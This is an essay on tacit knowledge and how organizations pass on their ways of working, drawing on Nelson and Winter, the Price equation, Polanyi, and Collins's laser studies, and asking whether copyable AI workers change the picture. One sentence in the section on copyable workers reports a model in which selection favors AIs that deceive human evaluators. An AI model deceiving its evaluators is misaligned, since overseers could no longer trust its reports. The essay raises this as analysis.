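# Tacit Knowledge, Sticky Transfer and the Copying of Organizations Staffed by AI

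## Why does it matter whether organizations can pass on what they know?

Organizational inheritance is the passing of an organization's ways of working to a new unit, a successor or its own later staff. A retail chain that opens a branch in another city wants it to run like the chain's good stores. Engineers who leave a company to found their own take some of its habits with them, so the new company (a spin-off) starts as a partial copy of the old one. Staff turnover is a less visible case. A hospital ward can replace every nurse over ten years and still work in much the same way if each newcomer learned what the others knew.

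If organizations could pass on their ways of working intact, the good ones could multiply. But the transfer often goes badly, and a hard-won way of working may well be lost when the group that developed it is gone. One reason is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words or instructions. Another is what management researchers call stickiness, the difficulty of moving knowledge from one place to another, even between two units of one firm. AI workers might change this, because a computer file can be copied exactly. How much they change depends on where an organization's knowledge is held.

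### Routines in the part of genes

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the subject much of its vocabulary. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they tried to explain what firms do without the textbook assumption that each firm picks the most profitable of many options. In their account, a firm mostly does what it did before by following routines, which are repeated patterns of coordinated work involving several people. Routines act like genes in that they persist, carry information about how to do things, and become more or less common as the firms that use them grow or shrink. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter judged that the approach had influenced research on strategy and organizations more than economics proper.

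Firms keep written records, but Nelson and Winter argue that organizations mainly "remember by doing". Besides having the necessary skills, a worker who knows the job recognizes signals and knows how to respond to each one, such as a half-built car arriving on the line, a draft landing on the desk, or the last working day of the month. Much of this knowledge is local. Instructions in plain English leave out where things are, and "promptly" or "too hot" has a specific meaning in each shop. A firm can therefore have all the inputs and instructions it needs and still be unable to produce anything, because its people do not yet respond correctly to one another.

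Turnover threatens a routine when only one person has some important piece of knowledge. That may be a feel for which of several competing demands comes first, or what to do when a certain machine vibrates too much. The replacement has to rebuild the role from whatever clues the predecessor left and from the advice of colleagues, some of whom will use the occasion to reshape the job in their own favor, so the new version is unlikely to match the old one closely. Nelson and Winter say the routine will "mutate", and as in biology, undirected changes to one part of a tightly connected system tend to do harm. Someone who understood the whole system could avoid the harmful changes, but nobody understands the whole of a complex organization.

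Opening a second plant raises the same problem on a larger scale. The firm has a great advantage over outsiders because it can use the old plant as a template, a working example that copiers can inspect and consult. Nobody has to write down how the whole plant works, or even understand it. Each person in the new plant learns one role from the person who holds it in the old plant, or the veteran moves to the new plant and leaves a trained successor behind. Because the roles fit together in the old plant, they will fit together in the new one if each is copied accurately enough. A few experienced people may help the new plant a great deal, and losing them may do the old plant little harm. But some veterans teach badly, and some would rather not reveal how easy the job is or which shortcuts they take. A working routine also depends on personal relationships. Nelson and Winter describe it as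 a truce between people with different interests, and a personnel department cannot hire a matching set of people to keep the same truce. So the routine also changes when a plant is copied, which is tolerable as long as the new plant is about as efficient as the original.

Some people who broadly like the comparison with genes have also criticized it. In *The Concept of a Routine*, Hodgson (2004) complains that Nelson and Winter used "routine" for both a capacity and the behavior it produces. Hodgson defines a routine as the capacity, which a firm still has after it closes for the night. This matters for copying because reproducing a department's output for one day does not reproduce its ability to handle the next. Hodgson also quotes Winter's 1990 admission that the question of how routines are inherited was "far from definitive resolution".

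Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, apply a stricter test of replication to routines. The original must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble it in the relevant respects, the information behind the resemblance must come from the original, and one thing must become two. Routines meet all four conditions. They spread when employees change firms or when consultants take a method from client to client. The firm carries its routines, and their survival depends on how well it does. But Hodgson and Knudsen concede that routines are "much inferior to genes" in how long they last and how faithfully they copy. A formula from evolutionary biology shows how much that inferiority can matter.

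### The Price equation

The formula is due to George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London around 1970. It splits the change in the average value of a trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

In a population of firms, the trait z is 1 for a firm that has a given practice and 0 for one that lacks it, so the mean of z is the share of firms with the practice. w is the number of successors a firm leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average trait of a firm's successors minus the firm's own trait. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when firms with the practice leave more successors on average than firms without it, and E stands for the average over all firms.

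The term Cov(w, z)/w̄ measures selection, which *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes as the change that comes from different parents having different numbers of offspring. The term E(wΔz)/w̄ measures transmission, the change that comes from offspring not perfectly resembling their parents. Nothing in the algebra is specific to living things, so it can also be applied to firms. Because the formula multiplies Δz by w, copying errors matter most in the firms that leave the most successors. *Price's equation made clear* explains that transmission covers every change that selection does not account for, so among firms it would include a successor's deliberate improvements as well as its forgetting.

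Suppose that half of all firms have a useful practice (z = 1) and leave three successors each (w = 3), while the rest lack it (z = 0) and leave one (w = 1). The average number of successors is 2. The covariance of w and z is the average of wz, 1.5, minus the product of the two averages, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which gives 0.5. Dividing by the average number of successors gives a selection term of 0.25. With perfect copying, every successor has the same z as its parent firm, so Δz is zero everywhere and the practice's share rises from 50% to 75%.

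If only half of the adopters' successors keep the practice, selection is as strong as before, but Δz is −0.5 for every adopter and the transmission term is 0.5 × 3 × (−0.5) / 2 = −0.375. The total change is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so the share falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though adopters leave three times as many successors as other firms. Counting firms gives the same answer. Out of 100 firms, the 50 adopters leave 150 successors, and 75 of these keep the practice, which is 37.5% of the 200 firms in the new generation.

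Running the example forward, with the same numbers of successors in each generation and no firm picking up the practice from outside its own line, gives this:

| Generation | Share with perfect copying | Share if half of adopters' successors keep the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 29.3% |

The practice takes over if all of the adopters' successors keep it, but if only half do, its share falls toward 25% and stays there. To hold its starting share of 50%, it would have to survive in two thirds of those successors, and if it survived in fewer than one third, it would eventually vanish. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes the same kind of balance in biology, where selection raises fitness, mutation lowers it, and the population settles where the two effects cancel out.

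### Firms that compete but do not breed true

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, applied this reasoning to companies in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He argued that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics do not guarantee much evolution, although they are commonly thought to be enough to produce it. Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die. But much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, and a spin-off does not get a copy of them. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations, because the effects of anything earlier are lost. DNA copies with roughly one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact for another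 gene to build on.

Yudkowsky grants that incompetent firms go bankrupt and that this makes the surviving firms better on average. He compares firms to stars. Stars that explode early are missing from the night sky, but later stars do not inherit the longevity of the ones that remain. On this view, a company's complicated and effective features exist because people designed them, and bankruptcy adds only a little sorting.

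Yudkowsky also makes an argument in the essay that does not depend on bad copying. Even if corporations replicated with digital fidelity, he writes, they would so far have had at most ten generations. Besides accurate copying, complex adaptation by selection needs frequent births, many generations, and substantial variation in both traits and reproduction. His other example, tiny self-copying machines, fails because the copying is too good. If every machine is an exact duplicate, selection has no differences to act on, so the covariance between traits and reproduction is close to zero and nothing evolves.

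In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asks why excellent corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Firms differ in efficiency by large and lasting margins, so a superior firm that could copy itself should have many weaker rivals to displace. Branwen's answer is that corporations have variation and selection but lack replication. When a large company sets up a new one, the result may have none of the parent's "secret sauce". A company may even fail to replicate itself over time, and then it grows sluggish with age. By contrast, anyone who has the files of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, can copy it indefinitely, and every copy will play as well as the original. Branwen even suggests that, technology aside, the average corporation looks little more efficient than its counterpart of fifty years ago.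 That is an impression, and technology is hard to set aside because so much of it consists of new ways of working.

Both essays treat the firm as the thing that has to reproduce. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen instead treat the routine as the replicator, and a routine can spread without any firm reproducing. Their examples include accounting conventions and the division of large corporations into semi-independent units. Nelson and Winter likewise call imitation costly and imperfect in any individual case but powerful across an economy. So "corporations hardly evolve" looks too strong as a claim about single practices, some of which have spread widely. It is much more convincing as a claim about the whole combination of people, habits and mutual understandings that makes one firm better than another, which is what Branwen wanted to see cloned.

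### Workers that can be copied

The argument changes if the workers are AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input into output. They are stored in a file, and a copy of the file is the same model. The prompt is the text the model receives when it runs, including any standing instructions ("you handle refunds; never promise a delivery date"). An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Duplicating an AI worker means copying its weights, prompt, scaffold and any notes it has saved.

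In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Branwen's question and answers it. He writes that AI firms, unlike human ones, can clone their culture and institutional knowledge. A company that had the AI equivalent of its best engineer could run a million copies, with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Because the cost of training is spread over all the copies, the company could afford to give each one far deeper expertise than any human employee gets, including close knowledge of every system the company relies on. It could also copy a small team that had worked unusually well together, keeping its mix of skills, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects at once. In the terms of the Price equation, Patel expects transmission losses to fall to nearly nothing.

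He opens the essay by calling it loose talk and says he is 25% confident that it "roughly describes" how such firms will work. That figure covers his whole picture, including copies that merge what they have learned and a central AI that directs the company, so it is not his odds on the copying alone. He is also writing about future systems that can do basically anything a human can.

Even on those terms, there are three reasons for doubt. Patel starts with a model that already has the great engineer's judgment, but someone first has to get that judgment into the model. Copying a team preserves what its members know, but in Nelson and Winter's account a working routine also depends on customers, gauges, parts bins and people in neighboring roles. Finally, Yudkowsky's point about identical machines also applies to identical employees. A million exact copies preserve a good practice very well,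 but there is no better one for selection to favor until something makes the copies differ.

Being software does not guarantee faithful inheritance either. Harris models AIs that design their successors instead of duplicating themselves, and such a successor may have little in common with its parent. In that model, fitness may not rise and can even fall toward zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself, fitness converges on the highest reachable value. An organization that copies its workers perfectly will also copy their bad habits. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success, beyond what its real ability earns, selection favors deception along with ability.

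Whether Patel is right depends on what knowledge has to be transferred and where it has to go. He treats three transfers as one, though each can succeed or fail separately. The first is from people to a model. An insurance company, for example, has to get what its experienced claims staff know into an AI model through training, a prompt or the scaffold, including a senior adjuster's sense that a certain kind of claim is suspicious. The second is from a model to its exact copies, as when the company starts a thousand more instances with the same weights, prompt and scaffold. The third is from one workplace to another, as when the company puts some of those instances to work in a newly bought office abroad, where the forms and the law are different and colleagues use "urgent" to mean something else. Human firms have long experience of moving people and practices between workplaces and of teaching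 newcomers what veterans know, but they have never been able to copy a worker exactly.

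## What did Michael Polanyi mean by knowledge that cannot be told?

A claims adjuster has what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge if she can spot a suspicious claim but cannot say how. Polanyi (1891–1976) qualified as a physician in Hungary, became a leading physical chemist, and turned to philosophy fairly late in life. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he rejected the ideal of a detached, impersonal science and argued that all knowing takes skill. The slogan people still quote, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). According to *Kłopoty z wiedzą niejawną (tacit knowledge)*, a Polish study of the term, the phrase "tacit knowledge" occurs only twice in *Personal Knowledge*, in two different senses. That may be one reason later writers have used the term to mean several different things.

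### Attending from one thing to another

A carpenter driving in a nail watches the nail and judges each stroke by its effect. The pressure of the handle against the palm also guides the next stroke, but the carpenter is aware of it without focusing on it. Polanyi calls the awareness of the nail focal and the awareness of the pressure subsidiary. In tacit knowing, a person relies on some things to attend to something else.

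With practice, a person can come to rely on something without attending to it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) describes a person using a stick for the first time to feel their way in the dark. At first the person notices the stick jerking against their hand. Later the jerks seem to vanish, and the person feels the tip of the stick touching things. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) retells a similar example from Polanyi, in which a medical student learns to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the shadows of the heart and ribs, with a few spidery blotches between them, and suspects the experts of making things up. With persistence, the student gradually stops noticing the ribs and begins to see scars and signs of infection.

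Polanyi's best-known example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among strangers without being able to say which features they go by. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, mentions a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features that the British police used at the time. A witness picked the nearest match for each feature, and the police combined them into a portrait, which was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated even over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognized him only in a film that showed Gold walking about.

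### Why the details are hard to state

Some of the details never reach consciousness. Tiny movements of the eye muscles help people see an object as having a constant size, but nobody feels them. In an experiment by the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and colleagues, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch so slight that they could not feel it. The experimenters detected it by amplifying its electrical signal a million times.

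Other details are easy to notice, but focusing on them disrupts the skill or meaning they support. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers can paralyze their own playing. For anyone who says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, the word stops meaning anything. Polanyi explains this by arguing that a detail gets its meaning from the whole to which it contributes, so a person who attends to the detail alone loses the meaning. A list of the details would also leave out how they fit together. As Tsoukas points out, a student can memorize the bones, arteries and nerves without knowing how they intertwine inside a body.

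No pianist plays well while watching their own fingers, but a teacher can still describe the fingering after the piece is over. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the elementary movements that make up a skill and help with training. He also thinks that taking a whole apart deepens a person's understanding of it, provided they put it back together afterwards. The clash between the two kinds of awareness therefore limits what people can notice while they work, but it does not show that the details will remain unknown.

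### The bicycle

Cyclists stay up by steering toward the side on which they are falling. Polanyi gives the rule for how sharply they have to turn:

r ∝ v²/α

Here r is the radius of the curve, v the speed and α the angle of imbalance. For a steady turn, elementary mechanics gives the full formula r = v²/(g tan α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. A cyclist going 5 meters per second and leaning 6 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 24 meters. At half the speed and the same lean, the radius is about 6 meters.

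Almost no cyclist knows this formula, and learning it will not keep a beginner upright. The beginner would have to measure the lean and the speed, calculate the radius of the turn, and repeat the process before the bicycle fell over. The formula does not specify which movements of the arms and hips produce that radius, and it omits the wind, the loose gravel and much else to which a rider responds. Polanyi calls such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

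Instructions can still help, if the learner absorbs them. Polanyi imagines someone who has never seen a car learning a driving manual by heart. The learner finds the pedals from the pictures, tries out what the text prescribes, and slowly stops thinking about the text as the skill takes over. (Polanyi was a notoriously bad driver. Ray (2009), in *Rethinking Polanyi’s concept of tacit knowledge*, reports that the economist John Jewkes once walked in the rain sooner than accept a lift from him.)

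The sociologist Harry Collins, who divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, remarked in 2010 that a robot with much faster reactions might ride by following the formula, which would make this part of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that a robot elsewhere cannot change what a human cyclist knows or how they know it. Thornton seems right about the cyclist, but an employer who only wants the bicycle ridden may care more about Collins's point.

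### Rules for applying rules

Polanyi also made a more general argument, which philosophers call a regress because each step requires another of the same kind. Suppose an insurance company tells its new staff to refer suspicious claims to an investigator.

1. To follow this rule, a clerk has to judge whether the claim on the desk is suspicious. The rule does not settle that.
2. The company can add a second rule, that a claim is suspicious if the policy is new and the receipts are vague. The clerk now has to judge whether these receipts are vague.
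3. A definition of "vague" will contain words that also take judgment to apply, and so will any definition of those words.
4. A clerk who had to consult a rule before every judgment would never finish with a single claim. Clerks do finish, so at some point they apply a rule without consulting another one.

Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, finds versions of this argument in Kant, Gilbert Ryle, Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek. Kant wrote that a physician or a judge may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them. Polanyi concluded that the application of rules "must always rely ultimately on acts not determined by rule". A map, for example, is useless to someone who cannot match it to the streets. Polanyi therefore held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

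The argument shows that rule-following has to end in something other than consulting a rule, but not that this something is beyond description. Perhaps the company could write down every rule that its best clerk obeys, even though no clerk could look them all up. The last step also need not be a human skill. Nyíri thinks the regress "somehow loses its magic" in the face of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. By 1988 such programs were handling important areas of medical diagnosis. Getting the rules out of the specialists had been slow, because they rarely knew which rules of thumb they used. But once the rules were in the program, it did not need judgment to apply them. A computer carries out its most basic instructions because its circuits work that way, without first looking up another instruction.

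### What an apprentice picks up

Polanyi reasoned that if nobody can write full instructions for an art, a learner has to get it from examples. *Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics, examines the passage where he argues this. An apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master does not know. The apprentice has to trust the master, because copying only the steps that made sense would miss those that nobody can explain. So a society that wants to keep such knowledge "must submit to tradition", and an art that people stop practicing for a generation is "altogether lost".

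Skills can spread in this way. According to the LSE paper, methods of firing porcelain, cutting stone and making cement traveled widely among people who could not read. But the claim about loss is more convincing for some skills than for others. Nyíri recalls learning to cycle without an apprenticeship, "by constantly falling, and then sometimes not falling, off". If everyone gave up cycling for thirty years but a few bicycles survived, children could presumably learn again in the same way, because a rider who falls knows that something was wrong.

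In Polanyi's medical examples, by contrast, a student learning to hear a certain abnormal heart sound has to listen to patients with and without it, and someone has to know which are which. Once the last expert is gone, the student may listen for years without finding out, unless some other test can show which patients have it. By this reasoning, an organization is most likely to lose the skills in which only an experienced colleague can tell a newcomer that the work is wrong.

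"Altogether lost" also fits badly with Polanyi's own view of learning. He held that a novice who learns to recognize a type of specimen repeats, on a small scale, what the scientist who first recognized it did. If so, others can rediscover a lost art, though it may take a long time.

The development of a Japanese bread machine shows how a craft skill can be built into a machine. In the 1980s the electronics company Matsushita could not get its prototype to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer there, trained with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. Her loaves repeatedly failed, although she used the same ingredients as the baker. Once she had learned to knead, she could only describe the motion to the engineers as a "twisting stretch" and ask them to make the propeller move faster or more strongly. The engineers went to the hotel to handle dough themselves.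 After a year of trial and error, they had a machine with special ribs inside the case that held the dough back so that it stretched as it turned.

Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi told this story in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) as a case of converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, and much of management research adopted the idea. Tsoukas, who reprints their account, calls it a great misunderstanding of Polanyi. Tanaka had learned to make bread in a way that she could show in her work but could not formulate. Tsoukas seems right that words did not convey the skill, since "twisting stretch" meant little to the engineers until they had handled dough themselves. But by Nonaka and Takeuchi's account, the machine, which went on sale in 1987, reproduced the baker's stretching technique and the quality of the bread. Matsushita had copied a useful part of the hotel baker's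 skill without anyone putting it fully into words.

### Is knowing how just knowing a fact?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. One example is a sailor boy who can tie complicated knots and tell whether someone else is tying them well, but probably could not describe how to tie them. Ryle used a regress to argue that the boy's skill does not consist of facts he has in mind. If every intelligent act required intelligent theorizing first, that theorizing would require earlier theorizing, and nobody could ever begin. Nyíri finds the sailor boy example unconvincing because the boy might lack only a good vocabulary for knots, and people usually explain knots with pictures anyway.

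Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001). Knowing where the keys are means knowing, of some place, that the keys are there. Likewise, they argue, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They deny that this leads to a regress, because people can act on a fact without first contemplating it. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without thinking about it.

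But a person who watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way for me to ride" seems to know the right fact and may still fall off. So Stanley and Williamson add that the rider has to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of that way of riding as someone who can ride does. Critics have complained that this brings back Ryle's knowing how under another name. Whoever is right, a fact that people can grasp in the necessary way only by practicing is no easier to put in a manual than a skill that is not a fact.

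In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton ask instead what should count as telling. They regard tacit knowledge as practical knowledge tied to a particular situation. A master can convey it by demonstrating and saying "like this", but cannot put it into words that someone who wasn't there would understand. On this view, the master holds back nothing that the apprentice has to guess. Thornton cites a similar remark by Wittgenstein: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too."

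Polanyi had anticipated part of this. He thought that pointing at an example leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by an intelligent effort, and that a learner who bridges it has discovered something the teacher could not tell. Gascoigne and Thornton largely agree with him about what happens in the workshop but disagree about whether to call it telling. Their account is more useful for thinking about organizations because it specifies that the transfer needs a teacher, a learner and the work itself to be together. Someone who later reads "do it like this" in the minutes can't learn from those words how to do the work.

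### Three claims in one slogan

"We can know more than we can tell" may mean that the person who has the knowledge cannot state it, that nobody can state it, or that nobody can transfer it. People often confuse these claims, but an experiment Polanyi was fond of shows that the first can be true when the second is false. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, yet could not identify them when asked. Polanyi took this as striking confirmation that people know things they cannot tell. But the experimenters knew which syllables they had paired with a shock, so they could have written down what the subjects could not state.

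| What someone knows | Can that person state it? | Can anyone else? | How others can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which syllables bring a shock | No | Yes, the experimenters | From a list, or by going through the experiment |
| How to balance a bicycle | Usually not | In part, as a formula | By practicing |
| What a friend looks like | Only roughly | Only roughly | By meeting the friend |
| Habits of a master craftsman that the master has never noticed | No | Perhaps nobody | By apprenticeship |

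Polanyi clearly holds that people often cannot state what they know. It is less clear whether he also thinks that nobody ever could, and the LSE paper accuses him of inconsistency on this point. He writes that people can "rarely" specify the rules of a skill completely, and then only after extensive research, which implies that they sometimes can. He also says that expert judgment by eye or taste persists in science and technology only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that a creature can know how to do something without knowing the answer to the question of how it is done, but that an answer must exist, and if he is right, someone may eventually find it.

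The claim that nobody can transfer tacit knowledge has the least support of the three. Polanyi himself rejects it, since the apprentices he describes learn what their masters cannot tell them.

### Telling and duplicating

An apprentice has to build the skill anew, using the master's example as a guide. Another way to get a second instance of something is to duplicate it. A locksmith can cut a new key from an old one without knowing how the lock works or which ridges matter, and nobody has to understand a description. Polanyi's main arguments do not apply to duplication, because the regress concerns rules that someone has to apply and the argument about awareness concerns what people can notice and report.

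He comes closest to the question in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, where he imagines a physiologist who has mapped everything that happens in a man's eyes and brain while the man looks at something. The physiologist still does not see what the man sees, because he looks at the brain processes while the man attends from them to the world. This argument is about someone observing a brain from outside. If someone could build a second brain in exactly the same state, its owner would not be observing those processes and would presumably attend from them just as the first man does. Polanyi counts the traces that experience leaves in the brain among the things on which tacit knowing relies, so an exact copy would include them.

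Ray writes that tacit knowledge cannot leave people's heads "short of a brain transplant". He means to stress how firmly it is held there, but his exception implies that the knowledge would move with the brain. This is only hypothetical for people, because no surgeon can transplant a brain, let alone copy one.

Polanyi's theory of levels does not rule out copying something without understanding it. He argued that physics and chemistry cannot explain what a watch is for or how it tells the time, and that minds are even further from such an explanation. But a person who reproduced every part of a watch and assembled them in the same way would have a second watch that told the time, even without knowing what it was for.

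Polanyi rejected the idea that mental processes consist of explicitly identifiable steps that a computer could reproduce. This is again a doubt about what can be told, since a programmer would have to spell out the steps. He also refused to credit a machine with thought or feeling "however perfectly" it reproduced the outward actions of a mind, because he believed that a mind can be known only as living in a body. This leaves open whether an AI model can acquire what people never wrote down, and an insurance company may care only about the outward actions.

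However, duplicating a skill does not explain it. A company that could duplicate its best claims adjuster would have two people who could spot a suspicious claim, but still nobody who could say whether they were reacting to signs of fraud or just to bad handwriting.

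## What happened when laboratories tried to copy each other's experiments?

Scientists are supposed to describe an experiment well enough for others to repeat it, so laboratories are a good place to see how much a written description can convey. At the start of the 1970s, Harry Collins began to study physicists who were trying to build the same new laser. He thought they were learning something more like a language than a set of facts. Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him his paper was about tacit knowledge, and that he then put the term in the paper's subtitle.

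### Seven laboratories and one laser

A gas laser can give more power at higher pressure, but the electric current that drives it then tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defense laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by using pulses of current too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser instead of along it. Origin had the device running in early 1968 and announced it two years later, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". It was small and cheap, at perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

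Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built one or were trying to. He located them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the first articles, but found no others. He interviewed members of all seven in some depth, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. He distrusted surveys for this purpose because scientists often cannot say where they picked up a skill, and citations record only what someone has put into words.

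Collins could also tell clearly whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by whether its laser worked. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with him, a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had passed this test using written sources alone, even counting drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. This is weaker evidence about the limits of writing than it may seem, because the physicists who wrote the early articles mostly wanted to establish that they had been first. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A much more detailed article appeared later, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The laboratory first phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the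 call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum. Collins did not yet know whether that laser would work. He also accepted that physicists could reinvent the device without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory had built a more advanced version no more than six months after Origin did.

Every laboratory that learned to build the laser had been in contact with one that had already built a working one. Physicists told Collins about two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. Collins counted twelve main transfers between laboratories. In four of them, someone went to work at the source for a while, for example as a student or a visiting fellow. The others relied on visits and phone calls, often several rounds of them, because the first attempt to build the laser after a visit failed.

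### Copying what nobody understood

Visits helped partly because visitors copied things that nobody had thought to mention. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, connected by a wire to the top electrode. Physicists who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram, which does not show how long a wire should be, naturally put the capacitor on the bench and needed a longer wire. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows the rise of the current. This laser depended on very short pulses, so the versions with longer wires did not work.

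In the early days, even the successful builders may not have known that the lead mattered. They copied a short one from an existing design, Collins later wrote, "without knowing why". Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks how this can be tacit knowledge if nobody knew anything about the lead. The leads seem to have been short because builders copied them, not because anyone was sensitive to their length. Thornton is probably right that "knowledge" is the wrong word. But a laboratory that received only what its neighbor knew could still have built a laser that didn't work, because the neighbor might not have known that the lead had to be short.

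People who copy a laser by eye can also miss a difference in some component that nobody thinks important. A physicist at Origin once noticed, only because of his previous experience, that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A British group that came late to the field built what looked to them like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but it failed, and they gave up, unable to explain why. They may have missed a difference of this kind, or they may have copied the laser well and been unlucky. One physicist told Collins that big lasers of this kind worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably.

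The electrodes are an example of the opposite mistake. For one model of laser, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the right people. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

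So the builders of good lasers overlooked an important detail and insisted on an unnecessary one. Management researchers call this causal ambiguity, which means not knowing which features of a practice make it work. One of the developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced laser worked. Even an honest manual by this developer might have misled its readers.

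### Rivals and friends

Some of the failures had little to do with tacit knowledge and happened because laboratories held information back. Nearly everyone told Collins at first that visitors were welcome to look around, and nobody reported an outright refusal. But some laboratories showed visitors only part of their equipment. Others answered questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask could miss a great deal. One scientist said that he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

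The universities saw each other as competitors, and some feared that a larger laboratory would take up their ideas and get ahead. Most of them turned for help to a British defense laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon, which was so far ahead that it had little to fear from them. The other six British laboratories formed fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of these neither laboratory had heard of the other's work on the laser. Even after Collins told them the names, they arranged no new contacts. Friendship also mattered, and one connection in North America came about because a member of one laboratory had been best man at the wedding of a member of the other.

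Secrecy and rivalry make it hard to say how much of the skill could not be put into words, because a visitor would be left equally ignorant whether a physicist was unwilling or unable to explain it. Anyone could have explained the banister rail, for example, in one sentence over the phone.

### Twenty years of doubt about sapphire

Collins's second case involved a measurement that Western laboratories could not repeat for about two decades. A group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had measured the quality factor (Q) of sapphire, which indicates how slowly an object stops ringing after someone strikes it. The time the vibration takes to fall to half its size is

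t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

where f is the number of vibrations per second. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At the highest Q that Moscow reported, 4×10⁸, the ringing would take about 37 minutes to fall by half. At 5×10⁷ it would take less than 5 minutes. (Collins writes that the ringing can last for tens of years, apparently because he took Q for a number of seconds.) Physicists who were planning detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they would add less noise.

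Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the Russian measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow measured a Q much above 5×10⁷. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that some Western physicists came to doubt the result, while others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals developed for military purposes. The failures were weak evidence against the Russian result, because many faults can lower the reading and hardly any can raise it. Energy can leak out of the crystal through the thread that holds it, the clamp or the remaining air, but a falsely high reading would require something to accidentally feed energy in at exactly the right frequency.

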